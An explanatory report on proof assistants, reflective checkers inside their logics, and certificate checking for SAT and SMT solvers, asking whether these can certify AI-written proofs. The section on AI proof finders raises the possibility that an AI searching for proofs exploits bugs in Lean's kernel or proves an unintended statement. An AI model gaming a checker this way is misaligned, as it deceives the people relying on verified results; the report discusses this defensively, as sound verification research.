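# Verified checkers inside proof assistants, and whether they can certify AI-written proofs, code and safety arguments

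## What is a proof assistant, and what is reflection?

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. It checks every step of each proof. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL4 are among the best known. Mathematicians use them for proofs too long or intricate for referees to check reliably. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk recall that Kempe published a faulty proof of the four-colour conjecture in 1879 and that the mistake went unnoticed for years. Engineers use proof assistants to show that a circuit or program behaves as its designers intended.

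Reflection is a way of extending a proof assistant from within. A user writes a checking program in the assistant's own logic, proves there that the program never accepts anything false, and then runs the program in place of a long written proof.

### Formal proofs and the kernel

A formal language has a fixed grammar, and each of its symbols is either primitive or exactly defined. A formal statement is a sentence in such a language. An axiom is a statement accepted without proof, and a rule of inference permits one kind of step from earlier statements to a new one. In the simplest style, a formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule.

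Trinity College Dublin's *A formal proof* proves 2 + 2 = 4 this way in ten lines. The language has a symbol for zero and a stroke for "the next number", so 2 is 0′′ and 4 is 0′′′′. Two lines are the addition axioms x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. The other eight come from substituting particular numbers for x and y, adding a stroke to both sides of an equation, and replacing equals with equals. The proof is tedious to read, but a machine can check each line by comparing symbols, without interpreting them as numbers.

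Finding such a list is harder than checking one. Barendregt and Wiedijk note that provability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell for every statement whether it has a proof, but that it is decidable whether a given text is a proof of a given statement. The design of proof assistants relies on this difference. The check examines only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a buggy search program found it. A bug in the search program usually produces a text that fails the check, and the user loses some time. But a bug in the checking program can let a false statement into the library as a theorem, which makes everything later built on it suspect.

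Proof assistants therefore confine checking to a small part called the kernel and leave the search for proofs to programs called tactics, which users can write themselves. According to Lean's reference manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness because the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces. The same is true of plugins written by outsiders for Rocq, according to its manual.

How much belongs in the kernel is a matter of judgement. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, counted eight primitive rules in the HOL system of the time and well over a hundred in Nuprl, a prover for a richer logic. In Harrison's experience, the extra "obviously sound" rules that designers are always tempted to add for speed are often unsound.

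### Two classic designs

HOL and Isabelle share a design that began as a way to save memory. Paulson (2022) recounts in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that in 1972 Robin Milner's first prover, Stanford LCF, stored every proof in full on a computer that could address little more than one megabyte, and the proofs filled it up. For the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep only the theorems and discard the proofs, so he needed some guarantee that every stored theorem had been proved.

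The guarantee came from the programming language. Milner's team made "theorem" an abstract data type, a type whose values can be created only by a fixed set of functions, in this case the rules of inference. Paulson (2012), in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*, quotes the 1979 preface: "all values of type thm must be theorems". In Hurd's *Structure mlibKernel*, a small kernel of this kind, any program can take a theorem apart and read it, but only the primitive rules can make one. A user can write a tactic of any complexity on top of the kernel, and it will either fail or return something built by those rules.

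This security depends on the language's type system and compiler, and it leaves a sceptic no record to examine. Harrison mentions a 1993 version of HOL that provides such a record by logging each primitive step, so that a separate, simpler program can check it.

Rocq and Lean keep each proof as an expression called a proof term, a design that goes back to N. G. de Bruijn's Automath system of 1968. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and the statement "A implies B" is the type of that function. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement the user set out to prove. Such a kernel is a type checker, much like the one in an ordinary compiler but for a far more expressive language.

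Because the proof term is kept, anyone who distrusts the kernel can write another one to check it. Barendregt and Wiedijk call the possibility of independent checking by a small program the de Bruijn criterion. Harrison quotes a 1991 British Ministry of Defence standard that recommended much the same for safety-critical software and included a guess that such a checker might take ten pages of code. A presentation from Lean (2026) lists the reference kernel in C++, two kernels in Rust called nanoda and nanobruijn, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. In *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the developer ammkrn explains that someone who runs several such checkers has to trust only that they don't all share an error. They do all share the same logic, though, so none of them would catch a contradiction in it.

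### Equality by computation

The ten-line proof of 2 + 2 = 4 has a much shorter counterpart in Lean. The user types `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself, and the kernel accepts. It does so because Lean's kernel counts two expressions as the same when computation brings them to the same form. Addition on the natural numbers has a definition by recursion, whose two clauses are the two axioms of the ten-line proof turned into instructions. Writing S for "the next number", the computation runs

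2 + 2 → S(2 + 1) → S(S(2 + 0)) → S(S(2)),

and both S(S(2)) and 4 unfold to S(S(S(S(0)))). Equality of this sort, which the kernel settles by computing and for which nobody writes a proof, is definitional equality. Melquiond (2026), in *Rocq's Conversion and Reduction Engines*, states the rule behind it as follows: if two statements have the same normal form, any proof of one is a proof of the other. A proof of 2 = 2 is thus already a proof of 1 + 1 = 2.

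Two expressions can be equal without being definitionally equal. In Rocq, addition recurses on its first argument, so 0 + x computes to x, but x + 0 does not reduce while x is unknown. The equation 0 + x = x + 0 is still true, but proving it requires induction. Course notes from Imperial College London point out that `rfl` also fails to prove 2 + 2 = 4 when the numerals stand for real numbers; a stronger tactic is needed.

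The same notes add that definitional equality in Lean is undecidable in general, so checking a proof is not always guaranteed to finish. This does little harm to soundness, because a kernel that runs out of time at worst rejects a valid proof. But kernels do need ways to avoid unnecessary computation. Melquiond's example is 15! and 15 × 14!, which are equal by definition, though fully computing either in unary would produce more than a trillion strokes. Rocq's kernel compares the shapes of the two expressions first and unfolds definitions only when it has to.

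Andrej Bauer, on the blog Mathematics and Computation (2016), argued that a proof assistant should check a calculation by doing it again, and that encoding it as a long chain of equations is a design error. The kernel must then contain an evaluator, and the evaluator must be correct. Barendregt and Wiedijk concede that this is in tension with the demand for a simple checker, but defend it because the basic steps of computation are simple. That defence was stronger for the plain evaluators of the time than it is for Rocq in 2026, which can also compile terms to bytecode or machine code using the OCaml language's compilers, one of them modified.

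### Host logic and object language

A kernel that computes can run programs, and one of those programs could be a checker. A checker depends on how its input is written, but inside the logic 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number, so no function defined there can return "this is a sum" for one and "this is a numeral" for the other.

The remedy is to give the checker a description of the formula instead of the formula itself. A user defines a data type of small trees, in which "plus, with branches 2 and 2" and "the numeral 4" are different objects. The user also defines a function, called the denotation, that maps each tree to the number or proposition it stands for. This involves two languages. The host logic is the one in which people write the checker and prove it sound. The object language is the one whose formulas or proofs the checker reads as data. It can be as small as sums of whole numbers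 or as large as the language of Lean's own proofs, which is the object language for lean4lean.

### Three things called reflection

The word "reflection" has several meanings, and Harrison wrote his survey partly to sort them out. In computational reflection, a checker runs on data of this kind and the result becomes a theorem of the host logic. The survey *QED at Large* (2020) illustrates this with a function that takes a number and returns either a proof that the number is even or nothing.

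Logicians use "reflection" for principles which assert that whatever a system proves is true. Solomon Feferman gave them the name because they express the confidence someone has in a formal system when looking at it from outside. Harrison (1996), in *Metatheory and reflection*, distinguishes two forms that are easy to confuse. The first is a rule that lets the system conclude φ once it has proved, with no assumptions, that a proof of φ exists. If the system proves no false claims of existence, this rule yields no new theorems, though it may shorten the proofs of existing ones. The second is an axiom inside the system, "if φ is provable, then φ". It makes the system stronger, because when φ is a falsehood, the axiom amounts to a statement of the system's own consistency, which Gödel showed the system cannot prove if it is consistent.

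In programming, a reflective system is one that can inspect and change itself while it runs. The 1980s language 3-LISP, for example, let a program access its own interpreter as data. Such systems proved very hard to reason about, because a change to the interpreter can alter what every line of the program means. To address this, Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes requiring a proof for each change. In Amin's demonstration, one change to the interpreter makes a number at the head of a list multiply the rest, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. The system allows this change because Lean's kernel accepts a proof that it only extends the old behaviour. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists for it.

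This report is mainly about computational reflection. It returns to reflection principles when discussing whether a logic can justify itself, and to self-modifying programs where they bear on the same problems. In 1995, Harrison doubted that provers needed computational reflection at all. Only one major prover had used it, and not much, and he argued that the popular examples gained little from it. To show that two sums are equal apart from the order of their terms, a program has to do something like sorting whether or not it also writes out the steps, so a verified shortcut saves only a constant factor. Harrison allowed that this factor could be considerable in long calculations, and the method later became useful for such calculations.

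### Running a checker inside or outside the logic

Suppose someone has written a checker in Lean and proved a soundness theorem there, which states that everything the checker accepts is true. The kernel can run the checker on an input by definitional equality. If the checker accepts, that fact is itself proved in Lean, so the soundness theorem applies to it. The conclusion is an ordinary theorem, which people can cite in further proofs and recheck with another kernel.

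They can also compile the checker and run it as an ordinary program, which is usually much faster. A successful check then prints "yes" but adds no theorem to the host logic. The soundness theorem still holds, but it is about the function defined in the logic, not the compiled program. To apply the theorem to that "yes", they have to believe that the compiler translated the function faithfully and that the machine ran it correctly, which may be perfectly reasonable.

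Harrison called this last step, from a function in the logic to working code that appears to match it, "a glaring leap of faith". Boyer and Moore's NQTHM, the one major prover that had used reflection, took the step with some care. Once a user had proved a simplifying function correct, the system installed a compiled version in the Lisp dialect INTERLISP. Unlike numbers in the logic, INTERLISP's whole numbers had a maximum size and silently wrapped round beyond it. Boyer and Moore wrote a special addition function that failed on overflow, although no theorem required them to.

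Lean lets a proof combine the two modes and records when it does. A tactic can run compiled code and have the kernel accept the result without checking it. The theorem then depends on an extra axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, which appears when a user lists the theorem's axioms. According to Lean's guide to validating proofs, the external checkers it describes cannot recheck such a theorem because they have no access to the compiler.

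### An AI as the proof finder

The proof finder in these designs doesn't have to be a tactic that a person wrote. Amin's list of possible proposers includes a language model, a human and a search procedure. But a system that searches hard for anything the kernel will accept may find a flaw in the kernel before it finds a proof, while a buggy tactic would hit such a flaw only by accident. Lean's guide therefore classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", along with code written to trick the user.

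An AI system called Gauss produced a large Lean proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem. In September 2025, Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, went through the usual tests for such a proof, such as whether Lean accepts it and whether it uses only the three standard axioms. Rute then raised two questions that these tests leave open: whether the AI had exploited a bug in Lean, in the kernel or elsewhere, and whether it had proved the statement people had in mind. Both questions bear on whether an AI can take the place of the untrusted proof finder, so that people can rely on what it proves without relying on the AI.

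## How does a checker inside the logic turn a computation into a theorem?

A reflective checker has four parts:

1. a data type whose values describe the statements to be checked;
2. a denotation function, which maps each such value s to the proposition it describes, written denote s;
3. the checker, a function that takes s and returns true or false;
4. a soundness theorem, which the user proves once: for all s, if check s = true, then denote s.

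To prove a statement, the user finds an s that describes it and has the kernel compute check s. If it evaluates to true, the equation "check s = true" holds by definitional equality, and the soundness theorem gives denote s, which is the original statement.

### Proving that 2048 is even

Suppose that evenness has two rules: 0 is even, and if n is even then so is n + 2. A direct proof that 2048 is even uses the first rule once and the second 1,024 times. A short tactic can produce this proof, but the proof term is large. *Library Cpdt.Reflection*, a textbook chapter on this technique in Rocq, points out that such terms grow faster than the number, because each use of the second rule also records the n it starts from. In unary notation those records total 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 2046 = 1,047,552 strokes, although Rocq can save memory by storing repeated pieces once.

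For the reflective proof, a number can serve as its own description, since it is already data. Its denotation is the proposition "n is even". The checker has three clauses:

- check 0 = true
- check 1 = false
- check (n + 2) = check n

The proof of soundness is by induction, with one case for each of these clauses. For 0, the number is even by the first rule of evenness. For 1, the assumption "check 1 = true" computes to "false = true", which is absurd, so this case cannot arise. For n + 2, the assumption computes to "check n = true", so n is even by the induction hypothesis, and n + 2 is even by the second rule.

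The whole proof for 2048 is now one use of the soundness theorem, with `rfl` as the proof that check 2048 = true. The kernel checks `rfl` by computing check 2048 → check 2046 → … → check 0 → true, which matches the right-hand side of the equation. This still takes 1,024 steps of computation, but the proof term doesn't record them. For 255, the same computation ends in false, so the kernel rejects the proof.

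The long proof still exists in principle. The soundness theorem for check is a function that turns a proof of "check n = true" into a proof that n is even. If the kernel can unfold the theorem's proof, fully evaluating the theorem applied to 2048 produces the chain of 1,024 rule applications.

A checker can also return the proof itself instead of "true", as the textbook chapter's evenness checker does, but this is wasteful. *MirrorShard* (Malecha, Chlipala and colleagues, 2013) changed the equality tests in a large reflective checker from functions that return proofs to true-or-false functions with a separate soundness proof. The time to build and check proofs fell by 40% because the evaluator no longer had to compute proofs that nobody would look at.

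### A goal with unknowns

The evenness checker works only on definite numbers. If n is unknown, check (n + 2) computes to check n and gets stuck. Most goals contain unknowns, as this one does:

(a + b) + (c + 0) = a + (b + c)

A person can see that each side adds a, b and c in the same order, but a function in the logic receives only the numbers and not the way someone wrote them, so this checker needs trees. A tree is either Zero, a label, or Plus with two branches, and the two sides become

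- left: Plus (Plus a b) (Plus c Zero)
- right: Plus a (Plus b c)

In the trees, a, b and c are only labels, and a separate table, the environment, gives the number each label stands for. The labels are necessary because a function can test whether two labels are the same but cannot compare two unknown numbers. The function denote maps Zero to 0, a label to its number in the environment, and Plus s t to denote s + denote t.

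The checker flattens each tree into a list of its labels. Zero gives the empty list, a label gives a list of one, and Plus s t gives the list for s followed by the list for t:

- left: [a, b] followed by [c] followed by [ ], which is [a, b, c]
- right: [a] followed by [b] followed by [c], which is [a, b, c]

The checker then compares the lists label by label and returns true. The soundness theorem is that if check s t = true, then denote s = denote t in every environment.

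Its proof rests on the lemma that the denotation of a tree equals the sum of its flattened list. In the lemma's proof, the Zero case is immediate, the case for a single label needs the law x + 0 = x, and the Plus case needs 0 + x = x and associativity. The user therefore applies the laws of addition once, in proving the lemma, and the checker doesn't apply them when it runs. *Library Cpdt.Reflection* gives the argument for any monoid, meaning any set with an associative operation and an element that leaves others unchanged. Strings are an example, with joining as the operation and the empty string as that element.

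Small changes to the checker make it stronger. Malecha and Bengtson's *Extensible and Efficient Automation through Reflective Tactics* describes a version that accepts whenever one list is a rearrangement of the other, which is sound if the operation is also commutative. This version proves x + 2 + 3 + 4 = 4 + 3 + 2 + x with a proof term proportional in size to the equation. A proof that rearranges the terms step by step is often at least quadratic in the size of the equation.

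### Why nobody has to trust the translation

A tactic outside the logic translates the goal into trees. This translation, called reification, runs in the opposite direction to the denotation, and no function inside the logic can perform it, for the reason just given. Melquiond (2011), in *Proof Assistants*, calls the tactic an oracle. It looks like a weak point, since a faulty oracle could give the checker trees unrelated to the goal.

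Suppose the goal is the false equation a + b = a + c, and an oracle, by mistake or design, gives b and c the same label. Both sides become Plus a b. The lists match, the checker returns true, and the soundness theorem applies. But the theorem proves only the equation those trees denote, which is a + b = a + b. Before the kernel accepts this as a proof of the goal, it computes the denotation and compares it with the goal. The two differ, so the kernel rejects the proof.

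The same comparison catches mistakes in the denotation function. If the function mapped Plus to multiplication, it would compute to a × b and the comparison would fail. A mistake in the checker would show up earlier, because if the checker accepted two trees with different sums, the soundness theorem would be false and nobody could prove it in a consistent logic. When the kernel runs the checker, people still have to trust the kernel, but not the four parts or the oracle.

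In practice, people can therefore make the oracle fast by any means they like. Malecha and colleagues first wrote theirs in Rocq's tactic language, and it took almost half of the total verification time, partly because Rocq rechecked the types of every intermediate tree. They replaced it with an OCaml plugin, which cut reification time for a test suite of ten examples from about 32 minutes to about 22 seconds. Like any other Rocq plugin, the plugin needed no audit. Gross, Erbsen and Chlipala, in *Reification by Parametricity*, instead reduced the oracle to two lines of the tactic language, which replace parts of the goal with variables.

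All this protection depends on the goal already being a formal statement in the host logic, so that the kernel can compare the translation with the original. When someone translates an English conjecture into Lean, or writes a formal specification of what a program should do, the kernel has no formal original to compare against. No denotation function maps the result back to the English, so a wrong translation can pass every check. Lean's reference manual states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement. The kernel can compare an AI's theorem with a goal that people wrote, just as it does for an oracle, but if the AI also wrote the goal, something outside the kernel has to check that the goal is the intended one.

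### Ways of running the checker

A computer can easily run the 1,024 steps for 2048, but useful checkers may need billions. Developers have therefore built faster ways to run these checkers. Some of these methods enlarge the trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for an accepted result to be true.

| Method | What computes | Addition to the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel reduction, as with Lean's `decide` | the kernel's ordinary evaluator | none |
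| Rocq's `vm_compute` | a bytecode machine inside the kernel | the bytecode compiler and machine |
| Lean's `native_decide` | code from Lean's ordinary compiler | the compiler, its runtime, and library annotations that substitute other code |
| HOL4's `EVAL` | a tactic that applies primitive rules | none |
| Compute function in Candle and HOL4 | a dedicated evaluator in the kernel | that evaluator |

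Kernel reduction is the most conservative choice for Lean and Rocq, but it can be very slow. In *cool paper on reification*, Ashworth (2018) tried the evenness example on the number 2000 in the Lean of the time and came to agree with Mario Carneiro, who had warned that computation in the kernel was possible but not fast. According to Lean's manual, `decide` can also get stuck on a function whose recursion depends on a separate proof that it terminates, because the evaluator then has to compute with that proof too.

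Rocq's `vm_compute` translates a term into OCaml bytecode, runs it, and translates the result back. Melquiond explains that the bytecode interpreter needs slight changes so that it can continue when a term contains unknowns. The proof term records that the kernel should use the same interpreter again when it checks the finished proof. Malecha and colleagues found that Rocq's ordinary call-by-value evaluator was considerably slower on large problems. Checking the resulting proofs took even longer, because they don't record how to evaluate them and the checker fell back on a slower method. However, `vm_compute` unfolds every definition it can, so a user who wants 2 × 9 to become 9 + 9 + 0 gets 18. In a program verifier, this turned statements about lists into statements about 32-bit words, until Malecha and colleagues found a way to hide chosen symbols from `vm_compute`.

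Lean's `native_decide` runs compiled code, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. Users must therefore trust the compiler and also any library annotations that tell it to run a faster function g wherever the source has f. If f and g disagree on even one input, the compiled code may return true where the kernel would compute false. A user can then prove both answers and, from the contradiction, any statement. Someone who wants to cheat can write such an annotation on purpose. For this reason, Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected that users were trusting both the compiler and "an unbounded set of extensions" to it. Lean's manual presents less concern about tactics that use compiled code for one fixed purpose, such as `bv_decide`, which settles statements about fixed-width binary numbers. The code they depend on is larger than the kernel, but it is fixed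 and its developers have vetted it.

Through Lean 4.28, the kernel called the compiler while checking these theorems, and they all shared the general axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`. In version 4.29.0, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0 (2026-03-27)* (2026), each computation that `native_decide` or `bv_decide` runs gets its own axiom, which asserts only the equation that the computation produced. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, explained that the tactic now runs the code itself and, if the answer is true, adds that answer as an axiom. The kernel no longer calls the compiler for these two tactics. Lean's developers have deprecated the older mechanism and plan to remove it eventually.

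Someone auditing a proof can now see which computations are assumed to be correct and, in an editor, jump from each axiom to the tactic that added it. An external checker should also be able to check the rest of the proof by accepting these axioms, but accepting them provides no new evidence that they are true. The proof still relies on the compiler and annotations as much as before.

In HOL4, evaluation traditionally goes through the kernel's primitive rules. Kumar describes the procedure in *CakeML*: find a part of the expression that matches the left side of a known equation, use primitive steps to replace it with the right side, and repeat. Nobody has to trust `EVAL`, the tactic that organises this, because every replacement passes through the kernel, but this also limits its speed. Candle, a version of the HOL Light prover whose soundness its developers have proved, has a special function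 for computation in its kernel. In *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle*, Abrahamsson and Myreen (2023) extended Candle's soundness proof to cover the function and found it several orders of magnitude faster on certain evaluation proofs. Åman Pohjola, Abrahamsson and colleagues then ported it to HOL4 with minor changes and ran the back end of a compiler inside the logic about ten times faster than before (*Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs*). The soundness proof covers Candle's version of the function, so HOL4 users have the somewhat weaker assurance that their code closely copies code proved sound.

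Many Lean users would like something similar. *Proofs by computation* (Mitra, 2025) lists the options as `decide`, which is inefficient; `native_decide`, which bypasses the kernel; and a custom proof-writing program for each kind of problem, which is a lot of work.

### Checkers that users can combine

The checker for sums handles only Zero and Plus. Reasoning about sums inside lists, or lists inside a program's memory, would require a new data type, checker and soundness proof. Malecha and colleagues built MirrorShard to avoid this. It helps verify programs that change memory, using separation logic, in which a statement about one region of memory doesn't involve the other regions. For example, a programmer who introduces a linked list proves a few lemmas about how the list is laid out in memory and gives them to the checker as hints.

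Separately written soundness proofs were hard to combine. If one proof fixes the environment as "natural numbers and strings" and another as "32-bit words and sets", no single run can use both. In MirrorShard, each proof assumes only that the environment contains the entries it needs, so two sets of hints work together whenever one environment can satisfy both.

On a benchmark that involves checking whether a chain of memory cells forms a linked list, the older tactics, which built ordinary proofs, ran out of time at length 32, while MirrorShard finished in under a second. But in full case studies, including a memory allocator and a search tree, Malecha and colleagues saw no clear change in overall speed. The comparison put MirrorShard at a disadvantage because the new system also modelled machine words exactly and proved that programs never access an invalid address. They also suspect that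 reflection had little to speed up, because well-organised programs hide their data structures behind interfaces, which keeps the statements to check small.

Malecha and Bengtson went further with Rtac, a small tactic language that exists inside the logic. Its basic tactics apply a lemma, try several options in turn, repeat, and so on, and each has its own soundness theorem. When a user combines them, the soundness of the combination follows almost automatically, so users can write reflective checkers without doing the inductions themselves. In these tests, Rtac competed with ordinary tactics that followed the same strategy:

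- For rearranging sums, the two took equal time at about 8 terms, and Rtac was faster on anything larger.
- For a simple program verifier on a program with 26 variables, moving half of the work to Rtac made it 31 times faster. Moving the rest brought the time from 151 seconds to under 2, a gain of almost 84 times.
- For moving quantifiers to the front of a formula with 16 conjunctions, Rtac was 42 times faster than the ordinary tactic and 13 times faster than a newer rewriting tool.

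Rewriting the program verifier's tactics in Rtac took a little over a day, including the time spent replacing Rocq's built-in procedure for linear arithmetic, which Rtac could not call. The speed gains were smaller when the kernel checked finished proofs. With an ordinary tactic, the kernel checks only the path the search found, but a reflective tactic records no path, so the kernel has to repeat the whole search. In the test with sums, the final check was faster with the reflective tactic only on much larger problems.

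### Harrison's doubt, thirty years on

In 1995, Harrison doubted that provers needed reflection. The argument depended on whether there are natural problems that a program can decide quickly, but for which there is no quick way to find a proof from primitive rules. Rob Arthan had asked this the year before, and Harrison thought that nobody had produced a convincing example. As a hard test, Harrison implemented binary decision diagrams, a compact way to store truth tables, in HOL with every step going through the primitive rules. Fast programs for these diagrams rely on shared data structures that a logic handles badly. The HOL version was about 40 times slower than a direct implementation, which is a noticeable difference but seldom decides whether someone can finish a proof. Harrison still named fast algorithms of this kind as the most likely exceptions, and expected a dramatic slowdown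 in arithmetic, where a prover has to infer digit by digit what the hardware does directly.

Harrison also expected reflection to be worthwhile only for programs that ran as real code, with arrays and pointers, because simulating a checker inside the logic would be slower than writing the steps out. Verifying such code was nearly impossible at the time. This is now the most outdated part of his argument. Once Rocq could compile the functions of its own logic to bytecode, users could write a checker as an ordinary function in the logic and run it at a reasonable speed, without having to verify a C or ML program.

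Harrison's argument was about HOL, which discards each proof once the theorem exists. He warned that his conclusions might not carry over to other systems, and noted that primitive steps were especially resource-intensive in Nuprl, which stores every proof. Rocq stores proofs too, and the gains measured for MirrorShard and Rtac are over tactics that fill memory with proof terms. They are good evidence that reflection helps in Rocq, but only weak evidence against Harrison's claim about HOL. HOL's developers did eventually put a fast evaluator in the kernel, which suggests that the constant-factor slowdown had become a nuisance for them as well, at least for tasks like running a compiler inside the logic.

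Rocq and Lean prove everyday algebra in different ways. Rocq's `ring` tactic proves equations such as (x + y)(x − y) = x² − y² by reflection. As Melquiond shows, it reifies both sides as trees, applies a soundness theorem to them, and has the bytecode machine confirm that the checker returns true. Lean's `ring` and its arithmetic tactic `norm_num` instead work out the answer in fast code outside the kernel and then build an ordinary proof of it, as Carneiro explained in the 2018 discussion that Ashworth started. Both designs have worked well for mathematicians, much as Harrison would have predicted for goals of this size.

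The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with computer calculations that nobody could check by hand. Georges Gonthier began a proof in Rocq with Benjamin Werner and completed it in 2005. It uses a list of 633 fragments of maps, at least one of which must appear in any smallest counterexample. The proof must then show that none of them can appear there, which means working through the possible colourings around the edge of each fragment. Gonthier wrote this test as a function in the logic, proved it sound, and had Rocq run it on every fragment. Like the proof for 2048, the proof for each fragment consists of one use of a soundness theorem and one computation, though here the computation is long.

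Harrison had thought that pure mathematics would probably not need fast procedures of this sort. A step-by-step version of Gonthier's proof exists in principle, because unfolding the soundness theorem would produce it, so his proof doesn't quite answer Arthan's question. But the step-by-step version would be impractically large, with a separate record for every colouring, and a constant factor on each step matters a great deal with so many steps.

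One of Harrison's objections still stands: it is hard to use reflection and also produce a low-level record of the proof for a separate program to check. An external checker that receives a reflective proof has to repeat the computation, so for a proof like Gonthier's it needs its own fast evaluator, which makes it larger and harder to trust. Harrison preferred to keep the search outside the logic, with a separate program finding the answer by any method and the prover confirming only that answer.

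## How can the output of an untrusted solver become a theorem?

The arrangement Harrison preferred was common long before language models wrote proofs, especially among users of SAT solvers. These programs take a formula made of true-or-false variables and look for values that make it true. Engineers use them to check hardware and software, often by asking for an input that triggers a bug. If the solver finds suitable values, the formula is satisfiable, and anyone can confirm this by substituting them. But there is nothing to substitute when the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no such values exist. People most want to rely on this answer because it means that the bug cannot occur.

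Solvers are complicated programs and sometimes give wrong answers. *A Matter of Trust* (Keller, 2013) describes two ways to handle this. In the autarkic approach, someone proves the solver correct and has to repair the proof whenever the program changes. In the sceptical approach, the solver produces a certificate to justify each answer, and a separate checker examines only the certificate. The sceptical approach is often less work, and developers can change the solver freely as long as its certificates keep the same form.

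A sceptical checker written inside a logic is a reflective checker that also takes a certificate from the solver as input. In *Reflecting Proofs in First-Order Logic with Equality*, Contejean and Corbineau built one in Rocq that takes a formula and a trace from an outside prover. They needed the trace because no algorithm can decide every formula of first-order logic. An algorithm can decide SAT by trying every combination of values, but a formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and a certificate lets the checker skip that search.

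### A refutation in two lines

SAT solvers work on lists of clauses. A clause is a set of variables and negated variables joined by "or", and the solver has to make every clause true at once. These four clauses are unsatisfiable:

1. x or y
2. x or not-y
3. not-x or y
4. not-x or not-y

The standard certificate format is LRAT (linear resolution asymmetric tautology). It writes x as 1, y as 2 and "not" as a minus sign, and it ends each list with 0. The whole certificate is

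```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Each line begins with a number for a new clause, followed by the contents of the clause and then by hints, which are the numbers of the earlier clauses that justify it. The first line adds clause 5, which is just x, with clauses 1 and 2 as hints. To check it, the checker assumes that the new clause is false and goes through the hints in order:

- Assume that x is false.
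- Clause 1 is "x or y". Since x is false, y must be true.
- Clause 2 is "x or not-y". Both parts are now false, which is a contradiction.

So x has to be true, and the checker adds clause 5. The second line adds clause 6, which is empty. An empty clause has no part that could be true, so it is always false and there is nothing to assume:

- Clause 5 makes x true.
- Clause 3 is "not-x or y". Since not-x is false, y must be true.
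- Clause 4 is "not-x or not-y". Both parts are false, which is again a contradiction.

The checker has now derived a clause that nothing can satisfy, so no values of x and y satisfy all four original clauses. Unit propagation is the step in which only one part of a clause can still be true, so that part must be true.

*Efficient Certificate Checking* (Pollitt) uses the same four clauses to compare formats. The older DRAT format has no hints, so the two lines would be `1 0` and `0`, and the checker would have to find the relevant clauses itself. This search is easy with four clauses but slow with millions. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced LRAT to remove the search. Removing it also made checkers simple enough to verify without great difficulty.

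Even so, people get them wrong. Clauses 1 and 3 on their own are satisfiable, since both hold when y is true. The line `3 0 0` adds the empty clause to them with no hints. Philipp (2026) found in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that lrat-check, a widely used but unverified checker, accepts this as a proof that the two clauses are unsatisfiable.

### Why an accepted certificate is enough

A verified LRAT checker has a soundness theorem that rules out such mistakes. For every formula F and every certificate P:

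if check F P = true, then no assignment satisfies F.

Lammich builds the proof in *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* from three facts about the steps above. Assuming that a clause is false amounts to fixing the values of its variables. Fixing a value that another clause forces loses no satisfying assignment. And if every part of some clause is false under the fixed values, no satisfying assignment has those values. So any assignment that satisfies the old clauses also satisfies the new one. By induction, an assignment that satisfied F would satisfy every clause the checker adds, including the empty one, which no assignment can satisfy.

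A certificate can also delete clauses to save memory. Deletions need no justification, because removing a clause never makes a formula harder to satisfy.

LRAT also allows RAT steps, which can rule out some satisfying assignments as long as they don't rule out all of them. For example, if z doesn't appear in a formula, the solver may add the clause z. This clause doesn't follow from the others, but any satisfying assignment will still satisfy them if z is set to true. Solvers use RAT steps for transformations such as symmetry breaking, which removes cases that are mirror images of others.

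The solver need not be trusted because the theorem covers every certificate. In the tool chain that Cruz-Filipe and colleagues describe, an unverified program adds the hints to the solver's DRAT certificate. They note that this program might even turn an incorrect certificate into a correct one, which would do no harm because the theorem depends only on the certificate the checker accepts.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the checker accepts every valid certificate. A checker that always returns false is sound but, as Contejean and Corbineau remark, useless. Lammich uses benchmarks to test for wrongly rejected certificates and doesn't prove that there are none, since a solver can fail to produce a certificate anyway.

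### Solvers that know arithmetic

A SAT solver treats "n > 0" and "n < 0" as unrelated variables that could both be true. An SMT solver (satisfiability modulo theories) adds reasoning about numbers, functions or other data, and its certificates need steps for each of these theories.

SMTCoq, which Keller describes, checks such certificates in Rocq and has three parts. The embedding (a data type with a denotation) and the checker (with its soundness proof) work as in any reflective proof. The third part is an OCaml preprocessor that doesn't have to be trusted. It converts certificates from different solvers into one generic format, so if a solver changes its output, the preprocessor has to change but the Rocq proofs don't.

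The checker still limits what SMTCoq can do. *Extending SMTCoq, a Certified Checker for SMT (Extended Abstract)* (Ekici, Mebsout and colleagues, 2016) lists support for the SAT solver ZChaff and for the SMT solver veriT on equalities and linear integer arithmetic, with work under way on bit vectors, which are binary numbers of fixed width. *Leapfrog* (2022), which presents a tool for proving network protocol parsers equivalent, reports trying SMTCoq and finding that it lacked quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"). Without a suitable certificate format, the tool instead uses its own plugin, which sends formulas to a solver and trusts the answer, so the solver is back in the trusted base.

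### Verified SAT checkers and their speed

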